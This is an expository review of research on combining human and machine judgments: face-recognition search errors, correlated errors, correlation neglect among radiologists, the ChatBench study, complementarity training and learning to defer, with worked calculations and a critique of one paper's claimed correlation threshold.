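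Natural talent helps about as much as specialist experience. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 76% on the same kind of test. They did not do significantly better than the examiners, and they still made an error on about one list in four.

White and colleagues argue that the search itself makes the task harder. In an earlier experiment, people made errors on 30% of lists of ten faces that other researchers had chosen from a much smaller collection. That experiment used photographs of each person taken on the same day, whereas passport photographs are often taken years apart. But ageing cannot explain why participants in White's study also made so many errors on lists that did not contain the applicant. A direct comparison with lists of randomly chosen faces would have been stronger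 evidence.

Close look-alikes may also explain why participants were right on 52.3% of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants but 48.1% of those for Caucasian applicants. This result was unexpected because people usually find it harder to match faces of an ethnicity other than their own. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more faces from which to find a close look-alike for a Caucasian applicant. White and colleagues had not planned this analysis and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

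In practice, the applicant would almost never be on the list under another name. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If staff picked a face from half of the lists that contained only look-alikes, they would wrongly suspect about 200 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. They would probably become more reluctant to pick anyone and then miss more real frauds.

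### Arrests after face searches

When police rely on a face search, choosing a look-alike can put an innocent person in jail. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested a Tennessee woman at gunpoint in July 2025. She was accused of bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

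ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a November ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky that lets Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit over his arrest go ahead. Police had arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits. The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

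According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy already treated face matches only as leads. Such a policy protects people only if officers look for further evidence. A witness who picks the same man from a set of photographs adds little, because a face similar enough to rank first in a search of millions may fool the witness too. Osorio cleared himself with evidence of where he had been, which did not depend on his appearance.

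These arrests can't show how often face searches lead police to the wrong person, because there is no count of searches that led to the right one. They also don't show whether officers compared the faces carefully and were fooled, or simply accepted the computer's suggestion.

### Averaging separate judgments

People and face recognition algorithms can work very well together when the faces they compare were not selected by a search. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, asked 57 professional facial examiners to judge 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. The examiners had three months and could use their normal tools. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

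The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median examiner scored 0.93, the median student 0.68, and the best of four algorithms 0.96. They then converted each algorithm's scores to the examiners' scale and averaged them with one examiner's ratings. With the best algorithm, this gave a median score of 1.0, significantly higher than averaging two examiners' ratings.

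One of the weaker algorithms provides better evidence of diversity. It scored only 0.76 alone, far below a typical examiner, yet averaging its scores with an examiner's ratings worked about as well as adding a second examiner. It could make up for its lower accuracy only if its errors overlapped less with the examiner's than a second examiner's would. But adding the weakest algorithm, which scored 0.68, did not improve on a single examiner. The test had only 20 pairs, so it can't distinguish between very accurate combinations.

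This success does not carry over to a candidate list, even if the examiner rates the faces without seeing the algorithm's scores. Phillips and colleagues drew their pairs from photographs of 507 people, choosing pairs that earlier algorithms and human participants had found difficult. The four algorithms in the test had no part in this selection, so a high score from one of them was new evidence that two photographs showed the same person. In a search, however, every candidate is on the list because the algorithm gave it a high score.

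Suppose an algorithm gives a high score to one in a million pairs of different people, an examiner wrongly accepts 1% of such pairs, and their errors are independent. For a pair that neither of them selected, the chance that both are wrong is one in 100 million. But if the algorithm searches 10 million faces that do not include the right one, about ten will get high scores, and the examiner will see those ten. The chance that the examiner accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The algorithm's scores can do little to reduce this chance, because all ten are high.

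The calculation so far assumes that the faces the algorithm rates as similar are no harder than others for the examiner. If difficulty is correlated, and the examiner accepts 20% of these look-alikes, the chance of at least one false match rises to 89%. Averaging the examiner's rating with the algorithm's score could make this worse. If the examiner rates a look-alike −1 and the algorithm's score converts to +3, the average is +1, which supports a false match even though the examiner correctly doubted it.

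A second algorithm that was not used in the search could still help if it gave low scores to some of the look-alikes that the first rated highly. Phillips and colleagues found no further gain from adding their second-best algorithm to the combination of an examiner and their best algorithm. But that combination already had a median score of 1.0, on faces that neither algorithm had selected, so the result is weak evidence of how a second algorithm would perform on a candidate list.

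## Experiments on combining a person's judgment with a machine's

Phillips and colleagues tested face matching on only 20 pairs of photographs, too few to show when it helps to combine a person's judgment with a machine's. Larger experiments show how much a good mathematical rule for combining the two can help. They also show that the benefit is usually much smaller when people see the machine's answer and do the combining themselves.

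### Noisy photographs

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, took 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each one at four levels of noise to produce 4,800 images. Each of 145 participants classified 200 images and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Every image received at least six human answers. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images and gave a probability for each of the 16 labels. The researchers trained the networks on noisy images for different lengths of time, so that some versions performed worse than people and others performed better.

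People and networks often failed on different images. On some images, at most one of six people gave the right answer but at least four of the five networks did. On others, all six people were right and highly confident, while at most one network was right.

To combine a person's answer with a network's, Steyvers and colleagues assumed that each has a score for every label, which tends to be higher for the right label. Their method uses the network's scores directly and infers the person's hidden scores from the chosen label and the stated confidence. It estimates from images with known labels how well each set of scores separates right from wrong labels and how strongly the two sets are correlated. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the most probable label for each new image.

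The correlation between scores was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Adding a network to a person therefore usually helped more than adding a second person, even when the network was somewhat less accurate than the person.

Using confidence made the combined answers considerably more accurate. At the lowest noise level, they were right on 93.3% of images when the method used the person's and the network's confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes on each label, and on 89.5% when it used only their chosen labels. At the highest noise level, the figures were 74.8% and 63.6%. The network's confidence helped more than the person's, probably because the network gave a probability for every label and the person gave only one rating. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*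 adapts the method to language models, measuring a model's confidence by its uncertainty about each option.

### How far apart in accuracy the two can be

Steyvers and colleagues counted a person and a network as complementary only if together they were more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Whether they meet this standard depends on both correlation and accuracy.

Let d_H be the distance between the person's average score for the right label and for the wrong ones, measured in standard deviations, and let d_M be the same distance for the machine. If their scores have correlation ρ, the best combination has a distance d given by

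d² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²).

For two people of equal ability this reduces to 2d_H²/(1 + ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between people.

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the condition with correlations of 0.33 between person and network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. Suppose a person is right on 87% of images, which corresponds to a distance of 3 when there are 16 labels. By the formula, a network that is right on at least 71% of images will help this person more than a second, equally accurate person would. If the network is right on more than about 98%, a second network is a better partner for it than the person is. If the person's and the network's scores were uncorrelated, a network that was right on only 40% would still help the person more than a second person would.

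The results broadly matched this prediction. Across 320 comparisons of different networks, amounts of training and noise levels, the mixed pairs did best when the person and the network were similarly accurate. AlexNet, an older network, was sometimes too inaccurate to be a better partner than a second person.

The formula also shows what an ideal combination can do under the usual standard of beating each party alone. It can be rewritten as

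d² = d_H² + (d_M − ρ·d_H)² / (1 − ρ²).

The second term is never negative, so the combination is never worse than the person or, by symmetry, the machine. If the person is better than the machine, the machine adds nothing only when d_M equals ρ·d_H, in which case the machine's score is a noisier version of the person's. This result holds when the scores are combined using the true values of d_H, d_M and ρ, but a person who receives advice from a machine seldom knows any of these.

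### Teams that do worse than their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. They expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

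| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people advised by a more accurate AI can improve simply by always following it. This raises the question of why they should be involved at all.

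Correlated errors can't explain the second result. If a person and a machine always fail on the same cases, combining their judgments gives them nothing to gain or lose. A team that always followed its better member would have an effect of zero, however high the correlation. A team that did worse must have rejected correct answers from its better member.

The last two rows support this conclusion. The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is symmetrical, but the effect of working together changed sign depending on which of them was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

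Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments on different tasks, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for each. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. The people judging reviews could have scored 73% by accepting every suggestion the AI made.

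Results varied widely around these averages. The loss occurred only in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). For tasks such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Part of the problem may be that participants seldom had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same body of research and finds somewhat better results in studies where participants were told whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with a gain when participants also received this feedback, and with a loss when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not establish that feedback caused the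 improvement.

### A claimed limit on correlation

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that correlated errors explain why so many teams fail. They claim to have proved that when the correlation between the person's errors and the machine's is at or above a threshold, ρ*, no rule that uses their answers and confidence levels can be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

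When both parties have the same accuracy, a, their formula for the threshold simplifies to

ρ* = a² / (1 − a).

Guo and colleagues state that if both parties are right 80% of the time, the threshold is 0.8, but the formula gives 0.64/0.2, or 3.2. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules out nothing. The formula gives a threshold above 1 for any accuracy above about 62%. In a footnote, Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only for parties that do little better than chance. At an accuracy of 50%, it does give a threshold of 0.5. So the formula does not cover their own examples of two parties with 80% accuracy and two radiologists with 75%.

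The claim is also false independently of the formula. Suppose the person and the machine are each right on 80% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Both are then wrong on 18.4% of cases, only the person is wrong on 1.6%, and only the machine is wrong on 1.6%. If the machine were confident exactly when it was right, a rule that used its answer when it was confident and the person's answer otherwise would be right on 81.6% of cases. At this individual accuracy, the gain over either alone is 16 × (1 − ρ) percentage points, where ρ is the correlation, so it is positive whenever ρ is below 1.

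No real machine has such perfect confidence, and the theorem excludes it by assuming that each party's evidence is normally distributed. But the theorem fails even under that assumption. If the two parties are equally accurate and their evidence is jointly normal, the best combination multiplies the distance d by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation of their evidence. This factor is greater than 1 unless the evidence is perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.95, for example, accuracy on a yes-or-no question would rise from 80.0% to 80.3%. For equally accurate parties, the proof that Guo and colleagues sketch shows only that the gain shrinks towards zero as the correlation approaches 1, not that it disappears at any lower correlation.

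Their data are consistent with a gradual decline in gains as correlation rises. They analysed 4,000 pairs of a person and a network from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The 2,153 pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, and the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%. That interval includes small gains, so the result does not show that gains above the threshold are impossible. Looking for partners with weakly correlated errors is still sound advice, but a hospital should not reject a combination just because its correlation exceeds this threshold.

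### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy because they misjudge how much new information the machine adds. In the first section's example, a reader and a machine each estimated a 40% chance of cancer, and combining their independent evidence raised it to about 98%. But if both relied on the same shadow in the same image, the machine's estimate adds nothing new, and the probability is still 40%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent, and so counting the shared part twice, is called correlation neglect.

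Counting the same evidence twice can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose a reader begins with even odds and has two pieces of evidence. One favours disease by 3 to 1 and the other favours health by 5 to 1, so the odds are 5 to 3 in favour of health. The machine's output is based only on the first piece and gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease. A reader who treats this output as new evidence will count the first piece twice and arrive at 9 to 5 in favour of disease. This happens even though the machine's output was correct for the evidence it used and the reader had weighed both pieces correctly before seeing it.

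#### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for this error among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

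Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each estimate with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a statistically ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88.

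On average, the radiologists achieved none of this gain. They did pay attention to the AI, since their estimates were about 18% closer to its predictions when they could see them, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Having the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

The average included both benefits and harms. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and harmed their performance when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. It also made them perform worse on cases where, without it, they had been confident that nothing was wrong, which should not happen when someone uses additional information correctly.

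To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared several descriptions of how they might have updated their estimates. Each had the form

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before seeing it).

A radiologist who combined their own information with the AI's prediction perfectly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the prediction added to that information. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. They therefore gave the AI too little weight and ignored that its prediction was based on the same X-ray.

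Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced the benefit, but correlation neglect can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality, and for one patient the radiologist's estimate is 60% and the AI's is 30%. By itself, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality because it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent will become more certain. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which may well be a reason to become less certain. With the estimated weights, this radiologist would move from 60% to about 67%.

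Agarwal and colleagues calculated that neglect would push radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of their assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction moved them 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where neglect would push them in the right direction but not too far, it brought them 0.095 closer. In the rest, where they might overshoot, it moved them 0.032 further away, so the three effects almost cancel across all assessments.

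The specialists' verdict is an opinion, so an error they shared with the radiologists would go undetected. But the results held when the researchers constructed the verdict in other ways, and when they kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

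### When the team, the person or the AI does best

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the same two errors mathematically. In the model, a yes-or-no question comes with a pool of cues, which are separate, equally informative pieces of evidence. The person and the AI each receive some of these cues. A party's capability is the number of cues it receives multiplied by how informative each one is. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also receives, so when λ is 1 the AI has no new evidence to add.

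Two more numbers describe how the person uses the AI's evidence. Awareness runs from 0, for someone who ignores the overlap, to 1, for someone who allows for it correctly. Trust, β, multiplies the weight the person gives the AI. It is 1 for someone who gives the AI as much weight as their understanding of the overlap calls for, and lower for someone who gives it less.

A person whose awareness and trust both equal 1 never does worse than the person or the AI alone. Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for someone who ignores the overlap. Let τ_H and τ_A be the capabilities of the person and the AI.

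- The person does best alone if τ_A is below τ_H·(β + 2λ − 2)/β. This can happen only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2.
- The AI does best alone if τ_A is above a second threshold, which for β = 1 is τ_H·(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ).
- The team does best if τ_A is between the two.

The table gives an example from each region. The person always sees ten cues, which are enough to be right 76.0% of the time, and has a trust of 1.

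| AI's cues | Shared with the person | AI alone | Team, overlap ignored | Team, overlap allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 76.0% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| 18 | 9 | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |

In the first row, the person would do better without the AI. In the second, the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, even though the person counts five cues twice. In the third, the person still has one cue that the AI lacks, but the double counting hurts the joint decision more than that cue helps it.

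#### How a better AI can make the team worse

The first row also shows how a more capable AI can lower the team's accuracy. An AI that saw no cues would leave the person at 76.0%. If it sees one of the person's cues, the team's accuracy falls to 75.2%, and if it sees three, to 74.8%. All ten cues are equally informative and should count equally, but the person gives the ones the AI also sees twice the weight of the others. If the AI saw all ten, every cue would count twice, so the weights would be equal again and accuracy would return to 76.0%.

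The loss is small in this example, at most about 1.3 percentage points, but it would be larger for someone who trusted the AI too much. Low trust would limit the loss. With a trust of 0.285, the team in the first row would be right 75.9% of the time, almost as often as the person alone. But the same low trust would reduce the third team's accuracy from 82.2% to 79.7%, because the team would lose most of the benefit of a strong AI. Kong and colleagues therefore argue that more trust is not always better, and that the right amount depends on the AI's capability and overlap.

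Upgrading the AI can also make the team less accurate if it increases the overlap. Suppose a hospital replaces the AI in the second row, which sees ten cues and shares five of them with the person, with one that sees twelve and shares ten. The new AI is more accurate alone (78.1% compared with 76.0%), but the team's accuracy falls from 79.3% to 77.6%. Even if the person allowed perfectly for the overlap, the team's accuracy would fall from 80.7% to 78.1%, because the two now see only twelve different cues between them instead of fifteen. This is why a machine would be trained to have low overlap with the people who use it.

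### ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a study in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had access to one of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers who first answered without help and then used an AI that recommended a definite answer.

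| | Worker alone and with either AI | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 61.2% | – | – |
| AI alone | – | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI | 82.4% | 85.1% | 79.5% |

Access to an AI raised the workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but those who used GPT-4o were still significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. Those who used Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

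The workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the ideal weight. The main estimate of trust was 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.246 to 0.322, and a second method gave 0.254. Both are close to the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. The two estimates for the workers may exaggerate their distrust, because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over as many as 50 attempts. The workers saw only its answer in one conversation and could not have known that record, so they could hardly have given it full weight.

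To estimate how much low trust in the AI reduced accuracy, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question to choose between their answers whenever the worker's first answer differed from the AI's. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the AI's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

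The data provide much weaker evidence about workers' awareness of overlap. One estimation method put it at 0.315 and the other at 1, the highest possible value. Kong and colleagues conclude that workers made some allowance for the overlap, but that the data do not determine how much. One reason is that there was little overlap to notice. The researchers' preferred method put the overlap coefficient at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. These figures are also uncertain, because the other method gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing the order of the two models.

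ChatBench does not test the prediction that a better AI can lower a team's accuracy, because with a trust of 0.285 this could happen only if the overlap coefficient were above 0.86, and both estimates are far lower. Such a drop is more plausible for radiologists who look at the same X-ray as the AI, and they did show clear signs of double counting.

#### What stronger models leave for the person to add

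Language models have far surpassed GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b since the workers used them, and the published counts suggest how this affects what a person can contribute. GPT-4o was wrong on about 135 of the 1,160 questions in its part of the data, and the workers still answered 51 of these (38%) correctly. It was right on roughly 1,025, and the workers answered 89 of those (8.7%) incorrectly.

At these rates, a person improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 81% of the time. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the person would correct its errors on 0.8% of questions and introduce new ones on 8.5%, so the team would be right on about 90%. To match that AI's accuracy while correcting 38% of its errors, the person could reject no more than about one in 130 of its right answers.

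The workers treated the two AIs much alike, although one was almost ten points more accurate, so we can't assume that people adjust quickly to a model's accuracy. If a model were almost always right, people would probably follow it more readily than these workers followed GPT-4o. But a better model's remaining errors may be harder for a person to recognise.

On these quiz questions, the AI had all the information the worker had. A person has more to offer when they have information the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, radiologists were helped by the clinical history, which the AI did not have. That advantage would shrink if a hospital also gave the history to a newer AI.

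## Training or routing a machine around the cases people miss

Developers usually train a machine to be as accurate as possible by itself. If it will share the work with a person, they can instead train it to make the two accurate together, even if the machine then makes more errors on cases the person handles well. They can also leave the machine as it is and send each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Both methods rely on the person and the machine making errors on different cases, so they help less when both find the same cases hard.

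### An objective for the pair

Suppose a system sends a share q(x) of the cases of kind x to a reader and lets the machine decide the rest. Let h(x) and m(x) be the reader's and the machine's difficulties, as before, and let c be the cost of one reading as a fraction of the cost of an error. The pair's average loss is

Σ p(x) {[1 − q(x)]·m(x) + q(x)·[h(x) + c]}.

Ordinary training minimises Σ p(x) m(x), which counts every machine error equally. The pair's loss weights a machine error on x by 1 − q(x), the share of such cases that the machine decides, so errors on cases that always go to the reader add nothing to that loss. A machine that can't learn every case well should therefore concentrate on those the reader gets wrong.

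For example, suppose a developer can train a machine in either of two ways:

| | Errors on common cases (90%) | Errors on rare cases (10%) | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2% | 40% | 5.8% |
| Machine A, trained for its own accuracy | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Machine B, trained for the pair | 12% | 5% | 11.3% |

If readings cost nothing, the reader should take the common cases and the machine the rare ones. The pair then errs on 4.8% of cases with Machine A but 2.3% with Machine B, although B is much less accurate alone. However, the reader has to judge 90% of the cases, while Machine A can work without a reader. The pair with B costs less overall than A alone only if an error costs more than about 17 times as much as a reading.

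Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, turned this idea into a training method. Their system simultaneously learns when to ask a person and how to answer. During training, q(x) can be any fraction between 0 and 1, and the system's answer blends the person's answer, with weight q(x), and the machine's prediction, with weight 1 − q(x). Training adjusts the whole system to reduce the sum of the blended answer's error and the cost c·q(x). The researchers compared this joint training with a two-step method that first trains the machine for its own accuracy and then learns when to ask.

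Joint training helped smaller networks more. In classifying galaxies, one version of it reduced the total loss by an average of 39% for the simplest networks, but by about 9% for networks with two layers. In detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the average reductions were 4.5% for the simplest networks and less than 2% for those with two layers. A larger network can do well on more of the cases, so there is less need to favor some over others. Joint training helped more when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm.

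In the cancer data, more than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides. Joint training cut the machine's error rate in that group from 29% to zero but increased its errors on slides that pathologists almost always judged correctly. The total loss fell by only 2%. Only 127 slides had pathologists' answers, so the group contained about 13 slides, and the machine improved on roughly four of those.

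### When a person decides whether to accept the answer

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) considered a person who sees the machine's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. In their main experiments, a correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Solving a case alone took 0.5 off the score, and they assumed the person always solved it correctly, for a net score of 0.5. The person should therefore accept the machine's answer when its confidence is at least 75%. The machine's accuracy then matters only on the cases where it is that confident, and the researchers trained it to maximise the pair's expected score.

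The expected score rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the pair's actual score fell on all four real datasets. It fell from 0.575 to 0.500 on credit risk data and from 0.520 to 0.500 on reoffending data. A person who ignored the machine and solved every case would also have scored 0.5, so training had apparently produced machines that were never confident enough for anyone to rely on.

The formula for the expected score helps explain this. Suppose a machine is 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answers is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 for solving. But the formula scores each answer by the probability the machine gave to the correct answer, so accepting is worth only 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. At any confidence between 75% and about 85%, training therefore discourages reliance that would have helped. An exhaustive search over simple classifiers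 produced the same mismatch, so the training algorithm was not the only cause.

Bansal and colleagues also assumed that the person is equally accurate on every case. Their method can therefore direct the machine towards the cases where people would rely on it, but not towards the cases people get wrong.

### Complementing people without losing their trust

A machine that differs from people may also lose their trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who always keeps an answer they feel confident about. On other cases, the person follows the machine with probability

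r = 1 − (share of confident cases on which the machine disagrees with the person).

If training makes the machine worse on cases people find easy, they will see it contradict answers they are sure of and then ignore it on the cases where they need help. For a yes-or-no question, the two disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

H + M − 2·P(both fail),

with all three rates taken over the confident cases. If each errs on 10% of these cases independently, they disagree on 18% and r is 82%. If they make all the same errors, they never disagree and r is 100%. In this model, then, correlated errors increase trust.

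Amin and colleagues' theory excludes such correlation. It assumes that once the true answer is known, knowing whether the person erred doesn't help predict whether the machine did. This is a stronger assumption than independence on each fixed case, because it rules out some confident cases being harder than others for both parties. They consider it plausible because people's mistakes on easy cases tend to be scattered. They use it to calculate how much a single machine must sacrifice on the difficult cases to agree more often on the easy ones, and acknowledge in an appendix that the formula generally fails if errors are shared.

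Their solution is an ensemble of two machines. One learns to imitate people's answers on the cases they feel confident about, and the other learns the true answers on the cases they find difficult. For each new case, the person sees the answer of whichever machine is more confident. The researchers tested this on photographs of five kinds of object, which people recognise easily, and five breeds of dog, which they often confuse. They simulated the people using 4,644 human labels of 500 images. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time unaided.

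| Machine | Machine alone | Simulated person with machine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to imitate confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained on cases people find difficult | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single machine trained for the pair | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The machine trained on difficult cases was almost nine points less accurate alone than the standard one, but slightly more useful to the simulated person. The ensemble was more useful still, but it did not achieve complementarity, because it was 7.5 points more accurate alone than with the person. Amin and colleagues had stopped training each network early, at about human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about machines that are much better than people, and nobody has shown that real users would trust the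 ensemble as the model predicts.

Another drawback of the imitating machine is that it tends to confirm people's mistakes when they are confident. This does no harm in the model, where confident people never change their minds, but real people sometimes do when they see a different answer. The machine would deprive them of that chance, and would gain their trust by agreeing with them whether or not they were right.

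### Learning to defer

The alternative to having a machine advise a person is to assign each case to one or the other. Researchers call this learning to defer, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) points out that Madras and colleagues' method did not let the machine adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses.

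If readings are free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is simple: defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right on that case. The difficulty is in learning those two probabilities from examples. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The machine divides a total score of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", and chooses the option with the highest score. If s(y) is the score it gives to the true answer, the loss on a training example is

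−log s(y) − log s(defer) if the expert was right, and −log s(y) if the expert was wrong.

When the expert was wrong, the machine can reduce its loss only by giving the true answer a higher score. If the expert was right, a higher score for either the true answer or "defer" reduces the loss, but raising one leaves less for the other. Suppose that on some kind of case the answer is yes 70% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. The scores that minimise the average loss are 37% for yes, 16% for no and 47% for "defer", so the machine defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the scores would be 44%, 19% and 37%, and the machine would answer yes.

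Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, provided the machine is flexible enough. They also suggest giving less weight to −log s(y) on examples the expert got right, which shifts the machine's training toward the examples the expert got wrong.

A simpler method trains the machine for its own accuracy, trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compares the two. This also leads to the best rule if the machine is flexible enough, but a limited machine may waste its capacity on cases it should hand over. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line through the data and an expert who judges the larger of two groups perfectly. A line fitted to both groups is unlikely to separate the answers well in either. A line fitted to the smaller group works well there, and the expert can handle the larger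 one.

### How much routing gains

Suppose a machine errs on 30% of the tenth of cases where it is least sure, and people err on 10% of all cases. If people also erred on 10% of that tenth, sending it to them would reduce the overall error rate by 0.1 × (30% − 10%), or 2 percentage points. But if they find the same cases hard and err on 25% of them, the reduction is only 0.1 × (30% − 25%), or 0.5 points, and they have to read 20 cases instead of five to prevent each error. If they erred on 35%, sending them these cases would increase the overall error rate, even though their error rate over all cases would still be 10%.

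In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Developers need such ratings to train and evaluate language models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed with the majority.

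| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People rate the 280, AI rates the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but clearly more accurate on the 280 sentences, so routing raised accuracy by 1.6 points. If people had been as accurate on those sentences as they were overall, the gain would have been about 2.9 points, so correlated difficulty removed almost half of the potential gain. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, which may slightly overstate the improvement, although a range of other thresholds also raised accuracy.

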